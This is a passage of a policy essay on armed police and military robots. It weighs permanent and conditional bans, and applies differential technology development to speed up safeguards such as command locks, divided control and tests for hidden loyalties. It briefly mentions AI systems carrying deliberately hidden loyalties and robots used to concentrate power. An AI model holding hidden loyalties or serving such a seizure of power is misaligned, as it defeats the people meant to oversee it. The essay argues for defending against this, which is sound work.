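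A permanent ban gives nobody a reason to finish the safeguards, but that hardly matters for armed robots at polling stations, inside a legislature or facing a peaceful march. These uses have no military value and little policing benefit, so a country could give them up. A permanent ban on the army's armed ground robots would be much riskier, because their military value will probably grow. A conditional ban would suit them better. Waiting might start to have serious drawbacks around 2030, so Congress could require itself to vote by then on whether to keep the ban. If the vote never took place, the ban should stay in force, so that a leader could not end it by keeping legislators away.

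Any of these bans is easier to extend while an army still has people who can do the robots' work. The Senate's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to assess how using AI affects "essential warfighter skills", according to the Arms Control Association. The provision concerns fighting ability, but a similar assessment of military police and prison guards would show whether a government could manage if it had to withdraw its robots.

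### Speeding up the safeguards

If safeguards would otherwise arrive four years after the robots, a government can close the gap by delaying the robots four years, finishing the safeguards four years sooner, or doing two years of each. Finishing the safeguards sooner costs money, but it doesn't deprive soldiers or police of robots, so it is the better choice wherever it works.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general idea, which he called differential technological development, in his book *Superintelligence*. *Differential technology development* (2022), a working paper by Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors, turns it into the principle that governments and research funders should consider delaying technologies that increase a risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Its main example is climate policy, because low-emission technologies reduce the harm from older ones by replacing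 them. A later journal version, Sandbrink et al.'s *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), names defensive, safety and substitute technologies as three kinds worth advancing.

Safety technologies for police and military robots include locks, command limits and tests for hidden loyalties. Davidson told AXRP that far fewer people work on detecting loyalties deliberately hidden in AI systems than study accidental failures. Substitutes, such as a robot that carries a phone to a hostage-taker, would give police the benefits of armed robots without the weapons. By lowering *b*, they would make a ban easier to accept. Defensive technologies could include equipment to protect a legislature from drones, controlled by guards who answer to the legislature.

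Many safeguards are laws and institutions rather than machines. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues see merit in a definition of technology that includes "institution design principles", in *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, a summary of their working paper. That definition would cover a tested plan for a command structure with several independent keyholders, or a model statute that legislators could pass in a crisis. These are cheap to prepare. One per cent of the $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems in the Senate's spending bill would provide $62 million a year, enough to employ a few hundred engineers, lawyers and testers.

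The approach works only if someone can predict which technologies will be dangerous and can change the order in which they arrive. Sandbrink and his co-authors conclude that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. It may therefore still help with drones, which police and armies already own in large numbers. It may work better for ground robots, since few of them carry weapons yet and engineers can foresee the danger.

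Some safety research could make matters worse by speeding up the deployment of robots. Davidson points out that a president who doubts that robots will obey him would be unwise to build an army of them. Research that makes AI follow instructions reliably would remove that doubt. Funders should therefore favour work that divides control of the robots among several people, or lets outsiders check that control, over work that only makes robots more obedient.

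More money also can't speed up every safeguard. South Korea's Defence Ministry spent more than a year revising one article on unlawful orders, though it was not short of funds. Engineers can't fully test a lock on a humanoid that nobody has built. Even a finished lock is useless if the army buys robots without it, so faster work on safeguards would still need to be combined with a conditional ban.
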